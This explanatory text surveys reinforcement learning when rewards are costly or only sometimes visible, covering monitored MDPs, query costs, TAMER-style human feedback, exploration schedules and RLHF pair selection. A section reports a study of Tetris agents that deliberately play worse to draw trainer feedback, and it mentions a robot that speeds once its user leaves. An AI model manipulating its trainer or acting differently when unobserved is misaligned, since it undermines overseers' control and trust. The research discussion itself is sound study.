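$s$ and $a$ include both the environment and the monitor, but the reward model takes only the environment parts as input. It can therefore apply what it learns while the owner is watching to steps when the owner is out. This agent soon stopped asking for feedback. Like TAMER's, its reward model learns nothing from steps without feedback, but the agent still updates its value estimates on those steps.

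Parisi and colleagues had already proved that a version of this method that uses tables instead of neural networks finds the best policy. The proof requires that the agent can see every reward in at least some circumstances and keeps trying every combination of states and actions. The monitor must also be *truthful*, meaning it shows either the true reward or nothing.

People often don't meet the last condition, because they press the wrong button or press late. Users can also bias the reward model by staying silent selectively, even if every press is correct. If an action turns out well half the time, and the user praises every success but criticizes only half of the failures, the visible rewards average 0.33 instead of 0.

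### Paying to look

The simplest kind of monitor shows the agent a reward whenever the agent asks to see it, but each request carries a penalty. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, call this penalty the *query cost*, $c$. The agent receives every reward whether it looks or not, and tries to maximize total reward minus total query costs. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the example of a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap but having doctors assess each further patient costs £5,000, so at some point another assessment isn't worth the money.

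In a constructed example, a robot chooses between two actions at every step. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B's reward is also fixed, but the robot doesn't know whether it is 1 (probability 0.3) or 0 (probability 0.7). Seeing a reward lowers the robot's total by 1.

If the robot tries B once and looks, it expects to earn 0.3 instead of 0.5 and takes a penalty of 1 for looking, so it loses 1.2 on the trial. With a probability of 0.3, it learns that B is better and earns an extra 0.5 at every later step, an average gain of 0.15 per step. The trial is therefore worthwhile only if more than eight steps remain after it. If the robot tries B without looking, it loses 0.2 on average and learns nothing. In an ordinary task, where looking has no penalty, the trial would be worthwhile with only two steps remaining after it.

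If the task never ends, whether looking is worthwhile depends on the discount factor (gamma). The later gains add up to $0.15\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds 1.2 only if gamma is above about 0.89. A robot with a gamma of 0.7, as many early agents trained by people had, would never choose to look.

Krueger and colleagues point out that the best strategy in a bandit is to observe the reward for some number of steps at the start and then never again. An agent that doesn't observe the reward now will know just as much at the next step, but will have less time left to use anything it learns.

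Deciding when to stop is harder if rewards vary. Suppose B has a 20% chance of being a good action, which gives a reward of 1 on 80% of tries, and is otherwise a bad one, which gives a reward of 1 on 20% of tries. After one success, B is equally likely to be good or bad. Its expected reward is then 0.5, no better than A's, so a robot that considers only the next look will conclude that looking has no value. But a second success would raise B's expected reward to 0.68. A robot that allows for up to two looks should start looking if more than about 52 steps will remain afterwards.

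Query costs also make worst-case regret grow faster. Distinguishing two actions whose average rewards differ by $\Delta$ takes roughly $1/\Delta^2$ tries. In an ordinary bandit, each try of the worse action loses $\Delta$, for a total of about $1/\Delta$. If seeing each reward costs $c$, the queries cost about $c/\Delta^2$ in total. An agent that never learns which action is better can lose $\Delta n$ over $n$ steps. Regret is highest when $\Delta$ makes the loss from learning about equal to the loss from not learning. In that case, regret grows like $n^{1/2}$ in an ordinary bandit and $n^{2/3}$ with query costs. Over a million steps, that is about 1,000 compared with 10,000, ignoring constants.

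Krueger and colleagues propose the mind-changing cost heuristic. It estimates how many consecutive queries it would take for the second-best action to catch up with the best, and multiplies that number by the query cost. The agent keeps querying as long as the result is below a set multiple of the regret it expects from settling on the action that currently looks best. In simulated bandits with 10,000 steps, the heuristic never quite beat the other rules, but it was more reliable across moderate (2) and high (50) query costs.

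In a task with many states, some rewards aren't worth observing, however small the penalty for looking. If a corridor ends in a fork, the agent collects the corridor's rewards whichever branch it takes, so it should observe only the rewards in the branches. It can also learn the layout without penalty before it observes its first reward.

Krueger and colleagues assume that the agent can ask only about its current action and sees the reward immediately. A person would have to stay on call to answer, which takes up their time even when the agent doesn't ask. Krueger and colleagues suggest making the penalty for asking vary with the situation, but they don't study this.

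### Why optimistic agents don't look

Many exploration methods rely on *optimism*, in which the agent assumes the best about anything it hasn't tried enough, and so tries it. Schulze and Evans explain why optimism never leads an agent to observe a reward when observing it carries a penalty. An optimistic agent plans as if its hopeful guesses about the rewards were facts, so its plan never includes observing them, which would incur the penalty and add nothing to what it assumes it knows.

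Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one plausible version of the task at random and plans as if it were true, fails for the same reason. Q-learning fails more directly, because taking an action and looking at the reward always earns $c$ less than taking the same action without looking, so the agent learns not to look.

Schulze and Evans's algorithm, BAMCP++, simulates possible futures in which the agent accepts a penalty to observe its reward, updates its beliefs and acts on them. The method it extends, BAMCP, observed the reward far too rarely because it finished each simulation with a learner that didn't use the new observations, so they seemed to have no benefit. BAMCP++ instead trains a separate learner inside each simulation. It came close to the best possible performance on small problems and did better on larger ones than Q-learning with added rules for when to observe the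 reward. Schulze and Evans also found obstacles to using it on a larger scale.

Optimism also fails when the agent has to go somewhere to make rewards visible. Parisi and colleagues show this in *Beyond Optimism* with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end, close to the start, and a large coin at the right end. The agent can't see what the coins are worth until it presses a button, and it is penalized for pressing it.

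An optimistic agent first assumes that both coins are very valuable, so it takes the closer, smaller one and receives ⊥, which hides the reward. If it had seen the low reward, it would have lowered its estimate and tried the other coin. Instead, the estimate stays high, and the agent takes the small coin every time.

### Exploring without using the rewards

Parisi and colleagues' method, directed exploration, avoids this by ignoring rewards when it explores. The agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state, $N(s,a)$, where states and actions again include the monitor's. It makes the least-tried pair its goal and calculates

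$$\beta_t = \frac{\log t}{N_t(s_{\text{goal}},a_{\text{goal}})}$$

If $\beta_t$ is above a fixed threshold, the agent heads for the goal. Otherwise it takes the greedy action. It learns the way to each goal by Q-learning, with an artificial reward of 1 for reaching that goal and 0 otherwise. The agent always sees this reward, even when the user is not watching.

With a threshold of 1, the agent tries every pair about 7 times in the first 1,000 steps if it can reach them all in time, but only about 14 times in the first million, so the share of steps it spends exploring shrinks towards 0. The corridor robot has 88 pairs, because there are 11 cells, the user is present or absent, and the robot chooses between two moves and whether to call the user. If it can reach any pair within 20 steps on average, the paper's bound limits exploration to 22% of the first 100,000 steps and 2.6% of the first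 million.

In the 2024 experiments, the agent had to collect a large coin worth 1 instead of small ones worth 0.1, in several small grid worlds with hazards such as quicksand. Apart from a version with every reward visible, each world came with five monitors:

- One hid every reward other than 0 half of the time, at random.
- One showed the current reward if the agent asked, at a cost of 0.2.
- One had a button that switched monitoring on and off, with a cost of 0.2 for each step it was on.
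- One had several experts who charged 0.2, with only one of them available at a time.
- One showed rewards only after the agent had taken the right sequence of costly actions.

Parisi and colleagues compared directed exploration with optimism, epsilon-greedy exploration and three methods that add bonuses for rarely tried actions. All of them used a reward model to fill in missing rewards. Optimism worked best when every reward was visible and the moves had no random effects, but it settled on worse policies when half the rewards were hidden at random. Only directed exploration found the best policy in the vast majority of its 100 runs with every world and monitor.

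It did so by seeing many more rewards than the other methods, which would mean much more work for a person who had to provide them. The agent also keeps retrying every action in every state, including those it has already learned are harmful. This is acceptable in a simulated grid but not in someone's kitchen.

### Rewards that the agent can never see

Directed exploration is certain to succeed only if every reward is visible at some point. Some rewards may never be visible, for example because a supervisor never works evenings or a room has no sensors. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* covers *unsolvable* Mon-MDPs, in which the agent can never find out which policy is best. In these cases, the agent aims for the policy that would do best if every reward it can never see were as low as possible. Given a choice between an action known to lead to gold and one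 whose reward is permanently hidden, it takes the gold, even though the hidden reward might be larger.

The paper's algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, learns a model of both the environment and the monitor, and plans with that model in two kinds of episodes. In an *optimize* episode, the agent tries to earn a high return. If it has seen an action's reward $N$ times, it plans with the average plus a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N}$, which favours actions it knows little about. If it has never seen the reward, it assumes the lowest possible one. (It also gives bonuses for uncertainty about the monitor's costs and about where actions lead.)

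That caution alone would stop the agent from trying actions whose rewards are visible but hard to see. In an *observe* episode, the agent therefore ignores the task and tries to see rewards that it hasn't seen before. If it has tried a combination $n$ times without seeing the reward, it uses an optimistic estimate of the chance of seeing it next time:

$$\mu = 1 - e^{-\beta/n}$$

With $\beta$ at 3, this is 95% after one failed attempt, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred, so the agent gradually gives up. In practice, the number of observe episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. If the logarithm is base 2, about 10 of the first 1,000 episodes would be observe episodes.

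The paper proves that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best cautious one on all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3\,(1-\gamma)^5\,\rho}$$

$|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the length of the longest episode, and $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If a user looks up on 5% of steps instead of every step, the limit rises 20-fold. The paper also shows that, at least in bandits, essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence on $\rho$. The formula doesn't help with planning a real training session, though, because with a gamma of 0.99 the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$ alone is ten billion.

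The researchers tested caution in a grid with a treasure chest worth 1, gold worth 0.1, a snake worth -10 and several cells whose reward of -10 was never visible. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to reach the chest and avoid both the snake and the cells with hidden rewards, even when switching on the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time. Giving it a correct model of that monitor in advance cut its training by about 30%. Directed exploration kept entering the cells with hidden rewards. Across 48 benchmark tasks, most of them from the 2024 experiments or close variants, Monitored MBIE-EB did better than directed exploration in 43 and about equally well in the other five.

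The result for the hidden cells depends partly on how the researchers set up the test. Directed exploration started with random guesses about rewards. According to the paper, it would also learn to avoid those cells, given enough time, if it started with pessimistic guesses. The hidden rewards were as bad as possible, so the cautious agent was right to assume the worst. It would have avoided those cells even if one had held a second treasure chest.

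### Guessing a reward from similar situations

Both methods keep a separate count for every state and action, so they learn nothing about one plant from watering another. The simulated watering robot has more than $10^{18}$ possible states and needs a neural network that can generalize. Generalization can solve problems that are formally unsolvable. In one experiment from *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, the robot could see rewards only in the left half of the room, so it strictly had no way to determine whether plants on the right needed water. Because the plants looked the same in both halves, the reward model predicted the same reward, and the robot earned nearly as much in each half.

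The researchers then put four cacti in the unwatched half, where watering one carried a penalty of 1 that the robot could not see. The network's input distinguished cacti from ordinary plants, but the robot watered both about equally often. The researchers call this *overgeneralization*. The delivery robot that drove too fast after its user left made the same error.

Their remedy is to train 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models tend to predict similar rewards for familiar plants and may predict different ones for unfamiliar plants. At each stage of planning, the robot draws 10 models at random and improves its policy using the five that predict the lowest reward, or only the one that predicts the lowest.

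They tested this in a garden where the watched half contained both plants and cacti, and the unwatched half also contained plants of new types. Three binary features coded each type, with 1,1,0 for an ordinary plant and 0,1,1 for a cactus. The multipliers in the table compare each cautious robot with the ordinary one:

| What the robot watered | Ordinary reward model, times per episode | Worst 5 of 10 models | Worst 1 of 10 models |
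|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants, watched half | 3.28 | × 1.30 | × 1.29 |
| Ordinary plants, unwatched half | 4.13 | × 1.17 | × 1.16 |
| New type coded 1,0,0 | 4.01 | × 0.20 | × 0.19 |
| New type coded 1,1,1 | 0.10 | × 0.56 | × 0.41 |
| New type coded 0,1,0 | 0.01 | × 0.27 | × 0.25 |

The ordinary robot watered the type coded 1,0,0 about as often as a real plant, although the average varied a lot between runs. This code is the exact opposite of the cactus code, which may have made the type look like an especially good plant. The cautious robot watered this type four fifths less and watered ordinary plants more. But the method discourages watering anything unfamiliar, so a new plant that did need water would mostly go without. In this garden the robot could also see the penalty for watering cacti, so the test doesn't show that caution would have saved the cacti in the earlier experiment.

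The 2026 journal version of *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* adds a formal definition of overgeneralization and states the assumption that every reward the robot does see is true.

### Asking less as confidence grows

In *Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting* (Satici and Roberts, 2025), the agent asks for a reward only when its confidence is low. It measures its confidence in its actions and in its reward model, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence in its actions is high when it clearly prefers one action over the others, and confidence in its reward model is high when the model predicts a narrow range of rewards. The agent combines the two with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value. For example, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5. If the result is 0.25 or less, the agent asks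 for the true reward. Otherwise it uses the reward model's prediction.

An agent that is confident but wrong won't find out if it never asks. Satici and Roberts therefore reduce the agent's confidence the longer it goes without a reward. In one version, they divide it by $1+n$, where $n$ is the number of steps since the last true reward. At the maximum confidence of 1, this gives 1, 0.5, 0.33 and then 0.25, so even a completely confident agent asks on every fourth step.

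They tested the method in a grid world with keys and locks, a simulated robot arm that pushed a block, and a simulated car that had to park. The baseline in each task was a standard algorithm that received every reward. The table gives the rewards that the median run needed to reach its best performance, with its best score in brackets:

| Task | Baseline | Confidence only | Confidence that falls between rewards |
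|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and locks | 226,000 (996) | 116,000 (997) | 123,000 (967) |
| Pushing a block | 961,000 (-9.7) | Under 20% success | 216,000 (-9.0) |
| Parking | 431,000 (-5.53) | 27,000 (-9.15) | 101,000 (-5.51) |

With the adjustment, the agents scored about as well as the baseline but needed only about 22% to 54% as many rewards. The parking agent without it requested few rewards but learned a much worse policy. Large reward models also failed in the grid world, apparently because they fitted the early rewards too closely and the agent stopped requesting rewards too soon.

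This measure of confidence depends on the size of the rewards as well as on what the agent knows. If an agent values two actions at 1 and 0, its confidence in its choice is about 0.16 and it asks. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, the values become 10 and 0 and its confidence rises to almost 1, though it has learned nothing. Including the reward model's confidence may partly offset this effect. Krueger and colleagues' rule avoids the problem by comparing the penalty for looking with the reward at stake.

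A program supplied the rewards in all three tasks, as in the Mon-MDP experiments. A person pressing a button once a second would need 28 hours to give the parking agent its 101,000 rewards, whereas the people who trained Deep TAMER to bowl each pressed at most about 1,000 times.

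## How exploration schedules interact with the trainer's feedback

The exploration schedule largely determines which actions the agent is trying when the trainer presses to give feedback. This matters if the trainer gives at most 1,000 or so presses in a session. Most schedules count steps, which makes sense with a programmed reward because the agent learns something from every step. With a human trainer, an agent can take thousands of steps and receive very little feedback.

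### What DQN-TAMER's schedules count

*DQN-TAMER* starts with a 30% chance of a random move and lowers it by 0.1 percentage points per step, reaching 10% after 200 steps. A second schedule multiplies the weight on the trainer's reward model by 0.9999 at every step, so the weight halves in about 6,900 steps. Both schedules run whether or not feedback arrives.

In the first 200 steps, the agent makes about 40 random moves. If the trainer judges every step, the agent gets 200 labels, about 40 of them on random moves. If the trainer judges one step in ten, it gets only 20 labels, about 4 of them on random moves, for a maze with up to 256 combinations of cell and move. An attempt at the maze can last 1,000 steps, so exploration can fall to its minimum before the agent has reached the goal once.

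More generally, suppose an agent with $k$ possible actions moves at random with probability $\varepsilon$, and the trainer judges a share $p$ of its steps. The average number of visits to a situation before a given non-greedy action there gets its first label is:

$$\frac{k}{\varepsilon\,p}$$

With four actions and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, an $\varepsilon$-greedy agent needs on average 40 visits to a state before a given non-greedy action is tried and judged if the trainer judges every step, and 400 if they judge one in ten. Lowering $\varepsilon$ while $p$, the probability that the trainer judges a step, is small increases this wait further.

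The weight on the reward model has a similar problem. Suppose the agent takes two steps a second and the trainer is away for an hour. The weight halves in that time, so the trainer's advice counts for half as much when they return, even though the agent has received no new feedback that would justify relying on it less.

These figures are calculated from the published settings. Arakawa and colleagues tested the agents with more and less frequent feedback but didn't compare exploration schedules, so their results can't show how much of the harm from infrequent feedback a better schedule would have prevented.

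### Schedules that follow the feedback

A designer could instead lower the chance of a random move by 0.1 percentage points for every label received. With one step in ten judged, exploration would then take 2,000 steps to fall to 10%. The agent would make about 400 random moves in those steps, and the trainer would judge about 40 of them. Under the original schedule, the agent would make 220 random moves in the first 2,000 steps, with 22 judged, and would need 3,800 steps to reach 40 judged random moves. Each random move is equally informative under both schedules. The label-based schedule only makes more of them happen early, when the trainer is more likely to be there.

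If the trainer leaves after 50 labels, or stops pressing because they are satisfied, the agent will keep making random moves 25% of the time. Designers also have to be careful about whether they count presses or training examples. DQN-TAMER pairs each press with the latest three steps, so 20 presses produce 60 training examples from only 20 judgments.

The agent can also explore where the reward model is uncertain, for instance where several copies of it predict different rewards. It can then stop exploring in a cell that the trainer has judged many times and continue in one they haven't. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to decide where to ask for feedback. It compares this with asking at random, but its trainers are simulated.

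The three rules behave differently when feedback is rare or stops:

| Exploration falls with | Trainer judges one step in ten | Trainer leaves early |
|---|---|---|
| Steps taken | Reaches 10% after about 20 labels | Falls to 10% anyway |
| Labels received | Reaches 10% after 200 labels, or about 2,000 steps | Stays at its current level |
| The reward model's uncertainty | Falls mainly in situations like those the trainer has judged | Stays high in unfamiliar situations |

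Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, replaced the other kind of schedule, the one for the weight on the trainer's reward model. Their agent learns from a task reward and a trainer at once, and the trainer can step in at any time. It describes each situation by a list of features $f$, and keeps a trace $e$ for each feature that records how recently the trainer was teaching when that feature was active. The weight on the reward model is:

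$$\beta = c\,\frac{e \cdot f}{\sum_i f_i}$$

The constant $c$ sets the maximum weight. If the corridor robot has one feature per cell, $\beta$ is just $c$ times the trace for its current cell. Each step of training in a cell adds 0.2 to that trace, up to a maximum of 1, so five steps give the trainer's feedback its full weight there. Cells where the trainer hasn't taught the agent keep a trace of 0. When the trainer stops teaching, all the traces shrink at every step, so the agent gradually comes to rely on the task reward.

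The trainer had a button to start and stop teaching, so the traces recorded when teaching was on rather than how often the trainer gave feedback. The trainer kept their influence while watching in silence and gradually lost it after switching teaching off.

Knox and Stone tested this on the mountain car task and on balancing a pole on a moving cart. They used the reward model only to guide action choice, as DQN-TAMER does, because their experiments with finished reward models had shown that this worked better than adding predicted feedback to the task reward. In every condition, the agents with a trainer did better than a standard learner without one, and training from the start worked better than training that began after 20 or 25 episodes. But one of the authors was the trainer, and each condition had only three runs, too few to establish statistical significance. The comparison was with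 an agent that had no trainer, so it doesn't show how much the traces improved on a fixed schedule.

### Random moves and late feedback

When feedback is late, a random move can receive credit meant for the moves around it. In DQN-TAMER's experiments, the simulated trainer's feedback was up to two steps late, and the agent applied each feedback signal to its current move and the two before it. If the trainer judges every step and the agent makes one wrong move among many right ones, the wrong move receives, on average, its own -1 and two +1s meant for its neighbours, so its average label is +0.33.

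The right moves further away have an average label of +1, so the agent can still learn which is better. But the gap between the averages is 0.67 instead of 2, and individual labels are misleading. If the trainer judges only one step in ten, the 40 random moves in the first 200 steps receive about 12 labels, of which 8 are judgments of other moves. A random move that the agent tries once may get only one label. Two times out of three, that label is about a neighbouring move, and it will usually be praise if the agent is otherwise doing well.

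The agent could make its exploration easier to judge by repeating a random choice for several steps. With the delays in DQN-TAMER's experiments, repeating a wrong move for three steps would lower the move's average label from +0.33 to -0.47, because more of the trainer's presses around that time would be about that move. However, the agent would make three mistakes in a row instead of one, which is too dangerous for a robot near a staircase. These numbers, too, are calculated from the delay settings, and the paper did not test repeating random choices.

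Another reason to keep behaviour steady, according to Knox and Stone, is that people find it harder to give good feedback when an agent's behaviour changes often. One of their methods switched abruptly between the trainer's preferred action and the one the agent had learned from the task. They warned that this could produce many good and bad actions in a short time, making the trainer's feedback less clear. Frequent random moves are likely to cause the same problem.

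### Why TAMER agents act greedily

A TAMER agent avoids these problems by making no random moves. Knox and Stone's instructions for converting a standard learning algorithm to TAMER set epsilon to 0. The reason, according to Knox, Glass and colleagues in *How humans teach agents*, is that the trainer's punishment already makes the agent try something else.

The trainer therefore has to do some of the exploring for the agent. Knox and Stone suggested that if the agent wasn't doing something their Tetris trainers wanted, the trainers could punish more and reward less until the desired action appeared, and then reward it heavily. After training a mountain car, trainers had to speed it up, watch it for 50 episodes and punish it if it got stuck.

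For example, suppose a robot can stand still, move slowly or move fast, and estimates the value of each action from the user's feedback. It moves slowly first, and the user's praise raises the estimate for that action to 0.5. The other two estimates are still 0. A greedy robot keeps moving slowly, even if the user would have given +1 for moving fast. If the user now gives no feedback, the robot skips the update and never tries moving fast. With a learning rate of 0.2, giving -1 twice would lower the estimate for moving slowly to -0.04 and make the robot try something else. But the user would have to know that the robot can do better, and punish behaviour they like.

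Random moves would eventually solve this problem, though slowly. With epsilon at 0.1 and every step judged, the robot would get its first praise for moving fast after 30 steps on average. It needs that praise four times before its estimate for moving fast passes 0.5, which takes about 120 steps. If the user judges only one step in ten, it takes about 1,200 steps.

Relying on punishment also works poorly with people who mostly praise good actions and ignore bad ones. When feedback is late, the agent may attribute the punishment to a good action and learn to avoid it. When feedback is sporadic, the agent can repeat a mistake many times before it receives enough punishments to stop. If its estimate for the mistaken action is 1.0, it takes four punishments to bring the estimate below 0, or about 40 repetitions if the user responds to one in ten.

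Greedy choice worked in Tetris, but it may work less well in other tasks. Tetris pieces arrive at random, so even a greedy player keeps meeting new situations. A robot that repeats the same action in the same corridor would have to explore to get this variety.

### Exploring while someone is watching

Once the trainer has left, the agent gets no human labels for trying new actions. Trying them can still be worthwhile in DQN-TAMER because the agent also learns from the task reward, but an agent that learns only from its trainer gains nothing. If the corridor robot has learned to go forward but still moves randomly 10% of the time, it steps back on about 5% of its moves and needs about 11 steps to reach the goal instead of 10. In a more dangerous place, a random move could do serious damage with nobody there to stop it.

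It therefore makes sense to explore while the trainer is watching and stop when they look away. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018), in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, added this to policy shaping because they thought a robot that works for long periods was unlikely to be supervised continuously. When the trainer isn't paying attention, the robot uses only actions that have received positive feedback.

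This leaves the robot without an approved action in situations the person has never judged. *Information Transfer of Actions in Unexplored States using Policy Shaping* (Sarraf and Short, 2024) proposes two algorithms that choose actions similar to the ones a person approved of in other situations. The robot then has an action to try, but an action that was right in a similar situation may be wrong in this one, as with the cacti in the simulated garden.

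A later study, *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019), compared a version that uses active learning with one that doesn't. With the active version, people gave the robot 48.5% less feedback and completed 77.5% more of their other work, and the robot performed no worse.

A trainer's feedback can also improve exploration directly. In the treasure task, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the maze their agents had seen. Agents trained with human feedback learned to explore faster during the first 10 minutes, but the agents without a trainer later caught up. The advantage was greatest while people were giving feedback.

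People can also dislike exploration. In *Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration* (2019), participants gave feedback to agents that generated sounds. They enjoyed following the agents' exploration at first, but quickly became frustrated. All of them thought the agents didn't always respond properly to feedback, and one complained that the agent "keeps straight into it" even when they repeatedly expressed dislike. The paper suggests the learning algorithm, Sarsa, was a poor fit for this kind of interaction. A random move that repeats something a trainer has just punished looks to them like a failure to learn.

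### Acting worse when the trainer goes quiet

In 2012, Knox and colleagues tested Tetris agents that deliberately made worse moves when the trainer gave less feedback, which is nearly the opposite of exploring while someone is watching. They expected the worse moves to prompt more frequent feedback, giving the agent more to learn from.

The trainers were students at the University of Texas at Austin, in three groups:

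- The 19 people in the greedy group trained an ordinary TAMER agent.
- The 30 people in the reactive group trained an agent that chose worse moves when their own feedback became less frequent.
- The 30 people in the yoked group trained an agent whose moves got worse according to the feedback of a matched person in the reactive group. These agents misbehaved too, but not in response to their own trainer.

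The misbehaving agents ranked all possible placements for each piece by predicted feedback and picked at random from the best, the second-best, the one a quarter of the way down the ranking, the middle one and the worst. They were more likely to pick a low-ranked placement when feedback was less frequent. They calculated frequency mostly from the last piece or two, so after steady feedback, one piece without feedback lowered it from 1 to 0.2.

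Every 80 steps, the researchers saved what each agent had learned and tested it over 20 games. All the agents acted greedily in these tests, so deliberately bad moves didn't lower the misbehaving agents' scores. The greedy group's agents had still learned more, clearing significantly more lines than the reactive group's (p = 0.015) and the yoked group's (p = 0.024). The reactive and yoked groups didn't differ significantly.

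Feedback frequency didn't differ significantly among the three groups. The researchers then looked only at trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than 10 lines, since a "worse" move means little if the agent's best moves are also bad. This left 16 people in the greedy group and 10 in each of the others. In this subset, the reactive group gave feedback more often than the greedy group, but only with marginal significance (p < 0.1).

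The paper's introduction and conclusion nevertheless state that misbehaviour increases feedback, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The researchers chose the subset by how well the agents performed, and it includes 84% of the greedy group but only a third of each of the others, partly because they also removed anyone whose matched partner had failed. If people who give feedback more often train better agents, the few who succeeded with a misbehaving agent may have been unusually active trainers to begin with. The comparison between the reactive and yoked groups is fairer because both went through the same selection. The reactive group also gave more feedback than the yoked group, but the paper reports no significance test for that difference.

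Knox and colleagues offer two explanations for the worse learning. The first is that bad moves may have produced less useful examples, which taught the agent to tell mediocre placements from terrible ones when it needed to tell the best from the second-best. The simple reward model may also have become less accurate for good moves as it adjusted to the bad ones. The second explanation is that frustrated trainers may have given worse feedback. They suggest relabeling all the recorded moves with one fixed rule to test whether the choice of moves alone explains the difference, but they did not run this test.

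Researchers usually divide actions into exploitation, which means taking the greedy action, and exploration, which means trying another to learn about it. Knox and colleagues argue that this division is incomplete when a person is watching, because a bad move can also serve to change what the trainer does, for example by getting their attention. Anything the agent may learn about the move is incidental. Their point holds even though the experiment gives only weak evidence that such moves work. They add that an agent able to influence its trainer shouldn't always do so, because people's time is valuable.

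Agents can ask for attention without playing badly. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, had 51 people train Tetris agents over the internet. One group saw a bar graph of the agent's uncertainty, a second saw a graph of the lines it had cleared, and a control group saw neither:

| What trainers saw | Amount of feedback, relative to control | Lines cleared per game after training |
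|---|---|---|
| No graph | 1 | 927 |
| The agent's performance | 1.7 times | 1,242 |
| The agent's uncertainty | 3.9 times | 645 |

Both graphs significantly increased the amount of feedback. The differences in lines cleared could be due to chance, but the agents that received the most feedback clearly weren't the best. Li and colleagues think that people who saw the uncertainty graph concentrated on making the bars shorter. The agent measured uncertainty by how much the current board differed from the three most similar boards that had received feedback, so any feedback reduced it, even if it was wrong. An exploration schedule based on the same measure would stop exploring as readily after careless feedback as after good feedback.

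### Choosing which answers to compare

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model produces two responses to a prompt and a rater chooses the better one. A reward model learns from these choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, presents a method for selecting which two responses to show the rater, so that the rater's choice is as informative as possible.

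Their language model, a version of Gemma with 9 billion parameters, writes 16 responses to each prompt. The reward model has 100 small networks at its output, each of which makes its own prediction $p_z$ of how likely the rater is to prefer one response, $Y$, to another, $Y'$. The algorithm shows the rater the pair for which these predictions vary most:

$$\arg\max_{Y,\,Y'}\ \operatorname{Var}_z\bigl[\,p_z(Y \succ Y')\,\bigr]$$

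If all 100 networks predict a 50% chance, the variance is 0. The rater's choice is unpredictable, but every network rates the responses as equally good, so there is little to learn. If half of them predict 90% and the other half 10%, the variance is 0.16, and the rater's answer will show which half is closer to the truth. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so a measure of uncertainty based on the average couldn't distinguish them. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to say whether a comment is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

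Exploring by sampling several responses avoids several of the problems that arise with robots. A language model can write 16 responses and show the trainer only two, but a robot can't try 16 moves and then undo most of them. The trainer's choice is also recorded with the two responses compared, so the algorithm doesn't have to work out which behavior the feedback refers to.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched ordinary offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Better selection of pairs explains only part of this gain. The offline method collects all its comparisons from the original language model before training begins, whereas the new method updates both models after every 64 choices, so it keeps comparing responses from an improving model. It also adds a small positive constant to every training signal, which prevents the collapse in performance that earlier online methods eventually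 suffered. A better test of exploration is to compare the method with an online version that has these features but picks its pairs at random. The method that used uncertainty outperformed this version too, though the paper gives no separate figure for how many labels this saved.

Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold gain, with one million choices matching a billion in offline RLHF. This is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve to the results for each method, with $w$ as the share of comparisons the trained model wins against the original one after $n$ choices:

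$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods. The experiments used 200,000 training prompts with one choice each, so the projection extends the new method's curve to 5 times as many choices and the offline curve to 5,000 times as many. Small errors in the curves can therefore change the projected gain a lot. For the gain to rise from tenfold at 20,000 choices to 1,000-fold at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million choices would be about 230-fold.

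In these experiments, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, provided the labels instead of people and also scored the final results. It is much larger than the model it judges, and the researchers chose it partly so that its preferences would be as complex as a person's. But it answered every query and kept the same standards throughout. The experiments therefore show how much careful selection can reduce the feedback needed when every query gets an answer, but not whether the reduction would be as large with people who skip the hard comparisons. Those comparisons are likely to include many of the pairs this method would select.

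## Language models trained on their users' reactions

A paid rater answers nearly every comparison that a company sends. The users of a finished chatbot have no such duty, and most of them never rate anything. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart-shaped "Love Reaction" to about 0.1% of its messages. A company with enough users can still collect a lot of ratings this way, since 100 million messages would bring in 100,000 hearts. It also has other reactions to learn from, each with its own gaps:

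| Signal | When it arrives | What its absence may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rating or heart | Soon after an answer, or at the end of the conversation | Almost anything, since few people rate |
| Follow-up message | After the user has read the answer | The user was satisfied, or gave up |
| Edit to code or text | Minutes or hours later | The suggestion was right, or the user finished the work elsewhere |
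| Abandoned task | Only after a period without activity | If the user stayed: they were satisfied, or had no alternative |
| Purchase | Often several messages after the recommendation | The recommendation was bad, or the user was only browsing |

Follow-up messages are the most common of these reactions in long conversations. Liu, Zhang and Choi (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025) labelled 34 randomly chosen conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. In 30 of them, the user's second message contained feedback on the first answer. Most feedback was negative, such as a correction, a rephrased request or a question about something missing, and praise was rare.

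Finding this feedback automatically is hard. Liu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, search whole conversations for it. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

### One score for a whole answer

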